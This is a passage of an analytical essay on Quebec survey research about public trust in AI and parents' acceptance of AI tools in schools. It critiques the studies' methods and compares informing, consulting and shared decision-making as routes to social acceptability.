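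The survey also gives some idea of how fairness ranks among people's concerns. The fear that AI will reproduce or amplify biases already present online was held by 36% of users and 41% of non-users, well behind fraud and cybercrime (55% and 62%). Respondents also chose the conditions they considered necessary for companies and institutions to use AI responsibly:

| Condition | Share choosing it |
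|---|---|
| Guarantees that protect personal data | 58% |
| Telling the public whenever AI is in use | 58% |
| Systematic human supervision of AI decisions | 57% |
| Transparency about how the systems work | 57% |
| A right of appeal against errors or disputed decisions | 48% |
| Monitoring and accountability for the use of AI | 36% |

Almost half of respondents wanted a right of appeal, the condition closest to fairness. But that right protects people after a decision has gone wrong, and it would do little for a pupil who never learns that a tool has misjudged him. The Académie de la transformation numérique's survey did not offer equal treatment of different groups as a condition, so it has much the same gap as the school study.

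People are already using AI for sensitive matters without waiting for these conditions. According to Université Laval's *Le quart des internautes du Québec ont déjà demandé conseil à l'IA* (2026), a quarter of Quebec internet users have asked AI for advice about their physical or mental health. Yet in October 2025, only 16% of those who used generative AI or planned to were willing to give it information about intimate matters such as family or health in return for better answers. The two surveys asked different questions, and a person can ask about a symptom without saying whose it is. But use is an unreliable sign of trust, so a school or hospital would be wrong to assume that people who consult a chatbot at home have agreed to let it run their data through one.

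## Whether information and public participation change minds

If people reject a project because it seems dangerous, useless or badly run, a government can try to inform them better or give them a part in the decision. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier recommended both approaches in the 2017 Barometer to improve social acceptability, which they considered often low or very low in Quebec. The school study later tested, on a small scale, whether information makes parents more willing to accept AI.

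### Three levels of involvement

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier use a common classification of public involvement, in which each level gives the public more influence than the one before.

| Level | What happens | The public's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Decision-makers tell people about a problem, project or policy | None |
| Consulting | Decision-makers inform people, then listen to their views and collect them | Some |
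| Deciding together (*concertation*) | People debate the issue and take a real part in the decision | Shared power |

The BAPE mainly consults the public, hearing their views but leaving the decision to the government. If a school were buying new software, a leaflet would inform parents, and a meeting to collect their views before the purchase would consult them. Parents would share power only if they could help choose the software or reject it. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier discuss informing and consulting at length, but say little about how shared decisions would work.

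In the October 2016 survey, 83% of respondents said that the government should consult citizens or community groups about major projects and public decisions. Consulting independent experts was the only option with more support, at 87%. The two-page summary of the book, *Baromètre CIRANO 2017* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2017), reports instead that 83% wish to be consulted themselves. That goes further than the survey question, because a person can want the government to consult citizens without wanting to take part.

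When asked about their own involvement, 70% of respondents said they would give up time for information and consultation meetings. But the researchers admit that few Quebecers take part in the large consultations that already exist. Of the 840 respondents who wanted the government to consult citizens, 57% thought citizens should give opinions for it to consider, and 35% wanted them to play an active part in the decision. These groups made up just under half and about 29% of the whole sample.

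Many would have had trouble making their views heard, since 68% did not know where to look for information on risky projects and 53% did not know the BAPE. The government is poorly placed to inform the public by itself, because only 24% of respondents trusted its websites and publications for information, while 62% trusted independent experts. But only 14% made much use of experts, perhaps because researchers and doctors are harder to reach than a news website.

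### Two AI tools for schools

In the school study, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin described two imaginary tools to the 3,264 parents: a tutoring application for pupils, and a dashboard that would help teachers with daily tasks and analyse data to spot learning problems in the class. Parents said whether they agreed to each tool after reading the description, again after reading about its expected benefits, and a third time after reading about safeguards meant to answer common concerns.

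| Answer | Tutoring, first | Tutoring, last | Dashboard, first | Dashboard, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, without reservations | 24.9% | 37.2% | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| Yes, with reservations | 54.8% | 44.4% | 50.9% | 38.5% |
| Total yes | 79.7% | 81.6% | 76.5% | 79.8% |
| No | 16.8% | 15.0% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Don't know | 3.5% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Total agreement barely changed, but unreserved agreement rose by 12.3 points for the tutoring application and 15.7 for the dashboard (before rounding). Most of the change therefore seems to have been among parents who had already said yes. The number of parents who refused fell by 11% for the tutoring application (from 549 to 490) and by 15% for the dashboard (from 612 to 518). These are net figures, so some parents may also have become more doubtful as they read.

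Parents had good reason to move from a conditional yes to an outright yes if the safeguards met their condition, such as keeping the data secure. But the safeguards were promises about a hypothetical tool. A school that introduced the same application without them could not cite the 81.6% as support.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the information. The same parents answered the same question three times in one questionnaire, and the study had no control group of parents who answered three times without reading the extra text. Some parents may have become more favourable to the tools by thinking about them for longer. Others may have guessed that the researchers expected the favourable paragraphs to make a difference, and answered accordingly. With a control group, the researchers could have subtracted these effects.

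The published results omit the answers parents gave after reading about the benefits but before reading about the safeguards, so they do not show which had more effect. Even those answers would not have settled the question, because the safeguards always came second. Randomly assigning parents to read about only the benefits or only the safeguards would have separated the two effects. The scenarios also included nothing from critics of the tools, whom parents would hear in a public debate. Parents gave all their answers in one sitting, so the gain may have faded within a week.

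### The parents who always said no

De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin single out 356 parents, or 10.9%, who refused both tools at all three stages. They call this group the "Non inflexible" and write that any effort to raise awareness seems insufficient for it. That conclusion is too strong. These parents are in the group because they did not change their answers, so their failure to change is not a separate finding. They also resisted only a few short texts, which doesn't show that other efforts would fail.

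The consistent refusers were more likely than other parents to have only primary or secondary schooling and to live outside the Montreal and Quebec City areas. They were also more likely to say they knew precisely what AI and generative AI were, although half had never used a tool such as ChatGPT. They may have been overconfident, or they may have understood the technology and decided to avoid it. About 27% had the lowest score for perceived benefits, so most attached at least some importance to one or more of the proposed uses.

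The consistent refusers included 241 of the 258 parents who trusted no one with school data (the total is 257 elsewhere in the study). Of the roughly 3,000 parents who trusted someone on at least one point, only 115, or just under 4%, were consistent refusers.

Distrust is the obvious explanation for these refusals, though it cannot explain all of them, since 115 of the 356 refusers did trust someone. A parent who thinks that nobody will protect school data has good reason to reject any tool that uses them, and safeguards are little help if the people applying them are the ones the parent distrusts. Perceived risk was also highest among the consistent refusers, as the researchers' model would predict.

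Parents' opposition to AI may also have influenced their answers about trust. The trust questions concerned data that AI tools would use, so parents who already opposed AI in the classroom could have answered no to reject the whole idea. They might have trusted the same school with a paper file. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin leave open whether the refusals come from legitimate caution or from ideological resistance.

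Some parents may also have answered no out of habit, in protest or to finish quickly. Nearly one in five consistent refusers judged all seven risks certain and extremely serious, but sincere opponents could give the same answers. The researchers could have told the two groups apart by including a few questions where "no" favoured AI, or by asking refusers to explain their answers in their own words.

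The right response depends on why parents said no. Distrustful parents might accept a tool that an independent body had checked, but parents who object to AI in teaching would probably still refuse it. The survey provides very little evidence about what parents who clicked no without reading would accept.

### When information makes people more worried

De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin rightly warn that distrustful parents may see transparency as a trick. Parents can rarely inspect the software, so they must judge a school's account of it partly by what they think of the school. A parent who suspects a cover-up can see a long privacy notice as a carefully prepared excuse. Saying nothing would hardly help, so the school needs someone the parent does trust to check its claims.

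People who are better informed about a technology are not always more favourable to it. In *L'opinion des Québécois sur les gaz de schiste*, Montpetit and Lachapelle (2013) compared telephone survey responses from 1,531 Quebecers and 839 residents of Michigan and Pennsylvania. In Quebec, people who said they had heard more about hydraulic fracturing saw more risk in it and supported gas extraction less. In the two American states, being informed made no significant difference.

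Montpetit and Lachapelle trace the pattern to egalitarians, defined by the importance they gave to redistributing wealth. Across the three places, better-informed egalitarians saw more risk than less-informed ones, while information made little difference to everyone else. The researchers suggest that egalitarians paid more attention to news about danger because they feared that rural residents would bear the risks while private companies took the profits.

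People who considered environmental groups the most credible source were less supportive of fracturing than those who preferred another source. The gap was about one point on a five-point scale among people who had heard a lot about fracturing, but only 0.3 among those who had never heard of it.

This evidence is a correlation, and people who were already worried may have read more. The survey also recorded how much people said they had heard, not how much they knew. Much of what they heard was probably alarming. Of 15 articles on shale gas that three Quebec newspapers published in the summer of 2011, nine strongly emphasised the risks and none gave an optimistic analysis of the benefits. The parents in the school study, by contrast, read about benefits and safeguards. The two results are compatible if the effect of information depends on its content, its source and the recipient's values.

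In an experiment, Montpetit and Lachapelle also asked a random half of their respondents to suppose that experts from a credible public agency had clearly shown the risks of fracturing to be very low. They asked the other half to suppose that the experts had clearly shown the risks to be very high. In Quebec the agency was the BAPE, which 93% of those who knew it considered credible. Perceived risk moved in the direction of the hypothetical finding in both groups, which is better evidence of an effect than the school study's before-and-after figures.

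The effect was still too small to win Quebecers over. The reassuring report lowered perceived risk by about one point, from an average of 7.2 out of 10. The researchers estimate that perceived risk would have had to fall to about 4 before average support passed the midpoint of the scale. They add that experiments of this kind tend to produce larger effects than occur in real life.

The researchers suggest that changing the project might have reduced opposition more than changing the message. If a public company had extracted the gas and the whole population had shared the gains, egalitarians might have objected less or even been in favour. The survey did not test this, but the idea is useful for schools. A parent who objects to a company profiting from pupils' data may care more about a contract that forbids it than about a better explanation of the software.

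### Participation or persuasion

A more basic objection is that the idea of social acceptability favours the project. Boissonade, Barbier and colleagues (2016), in *Mettre à l'épreuve l'acceptabilité sociale*, argue that people who use the term commonly assume that a project is necessary and legitimate and will go ahead, which leaves only the question of how to persuade the public. Companies and officials then involve the affected groups in the process and teach them the virtues of compromise, but the decision changes little.

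Boissonade and colleagues, including Fortin and Fournis, also argue that this approach blurs the line between approval and resignation. A resident who stops protesting because the fight seems lost may appear to have accepted the project. The same problem can arise in surveys. The study counts "yes, with reservations" as agreement, but some parents who gave that answer may have wanted the tool with better protection, while others may have disliked it and assumed that AI was coming to schools anyway.

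Some of De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin's recommendations support the critics. They want schools to include parents actively and take their concerns into account, but their stated purpose is to guarantee a positive and calm adoption of AI. For the consistent refusers, they call for considerable investment in communication, awareness campaigns and targeted efforts to encourage acceptability. They concede that a refusal may be legitimate caution, so it is odd to treat it mainly as something to overcome. The education ministry commissioned the study, and Boissonade and colleagues observe that those who pay for such research often want to learn how to get change accepted.

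The charge does not apply to every attempt at persuasion. A school may properly correct a false rumour about its software, and one parent in ten should not necessarily be able to stop a tool that most others want. The charge depends on whether parents' objections can change the outcome. For the tutoring application, a school could let families opt out, which would respect those who refuse and probably cost less than a campaign to convince them. Opting out is harder with the dashboard because it analyses the whole class, so parents would need a say before the school bought it.

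### Can the public be wrong about AI?

One argument for informing people is that they misjudge risks. Past records can show this for floods, but there is often no comparable way to check people's judgments about AI. Researchers disagree sharply about how dangerous advanced systems may become, and a school tool that does not yet exist has no accident record.

The school study nonetheless defines perceived risk as a judgement that may overestimate or underestimate the "real" risk. A school could eventually measure some of the study's seven risks, for example by counting data leaks or checking how often software wrongly predicted that a pupil would pass. But measurement cannot settle how serious it is if teachers lose some of their freedom to judge. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier accept this point about energy and health policies, which they say involve citizens' values as well as technical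 questions.

People can be wrong about AI even when experts disagree. They may believe that the experts all agree, or hold a view that no expert would defend. They may also misjudge their own habits. In the school study, 83.1% of parents said they rarely or never shared personal data. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin think these parents share more than they reported, because everyday digital services collect data constantly. The researchers are probably right, although they did not check what the parents shared.

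De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin note that inaccurate information can also make people too optimistic, yet they propose special communication efforts only for the parents who refuse or distrust. Parents who dropped their reservations after reading a few reassuring paragraphs might need better information just as much.

### Proposals for AI

Obvia puts more weight on how institutions behave. In its October 2025 advice to the Canadian government, *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, Saba and Langlois (2025) write that trust comes not simply from communication but from rigorous governance, with transparent models, the participation of those affected and accountability for public and private bodies. This is a better answer to distrustful parents than the awareness campaigns the school study had recommended two months earlier.

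The advice is less clear about what participation would involve. Saba and Langlois call for ethical governance based on citizen participation, and ask the government to support activities such as Obvia's webinars, conferences and public exhibition. These can help people understand and discuss AI, but most are at the level of informing. The advice does not name a decision that citizens could make or block.

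Saba and Langlois recommend a mix of law and voluntary measures for disclosure, meaning what organisations must reveal about their use of AI. The mix would depend on how automated a system is and how large its effects are. De Marcellis-Warin leads a project with them on standards for sustainable development and for human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge. The team studies how voluntary standards could become consistent regulation without stifling innovation. CIRANO also lists her paper with Anne-Marie Hubert, Tania Saba and Thierry Warin, *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance*.

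Sustainability reports mainly help investors and regulators compare companies. A parent would need other facts, such as where the school's data goes, how often the tool is wrong about children like theirs, and who can correct a mistake. For parents who distrust the school or its supplier, an independent check would matter as much as the disclosure.

The Montreal Declaration, to which de Marcellis-Warin contributed, involved the public at an earlier stage. The Université de Montréal published it in 2018, after workshops in which citizens and experts discussed what responsible AI should mean. Obvia's researchers have since used the declaration's principles to build a checklist that helps teams identify ethical problems at each stage of an AI system's life. But the declaration is voluntary, so it gave the citizens who helped shape it no power to refuse a particular system.
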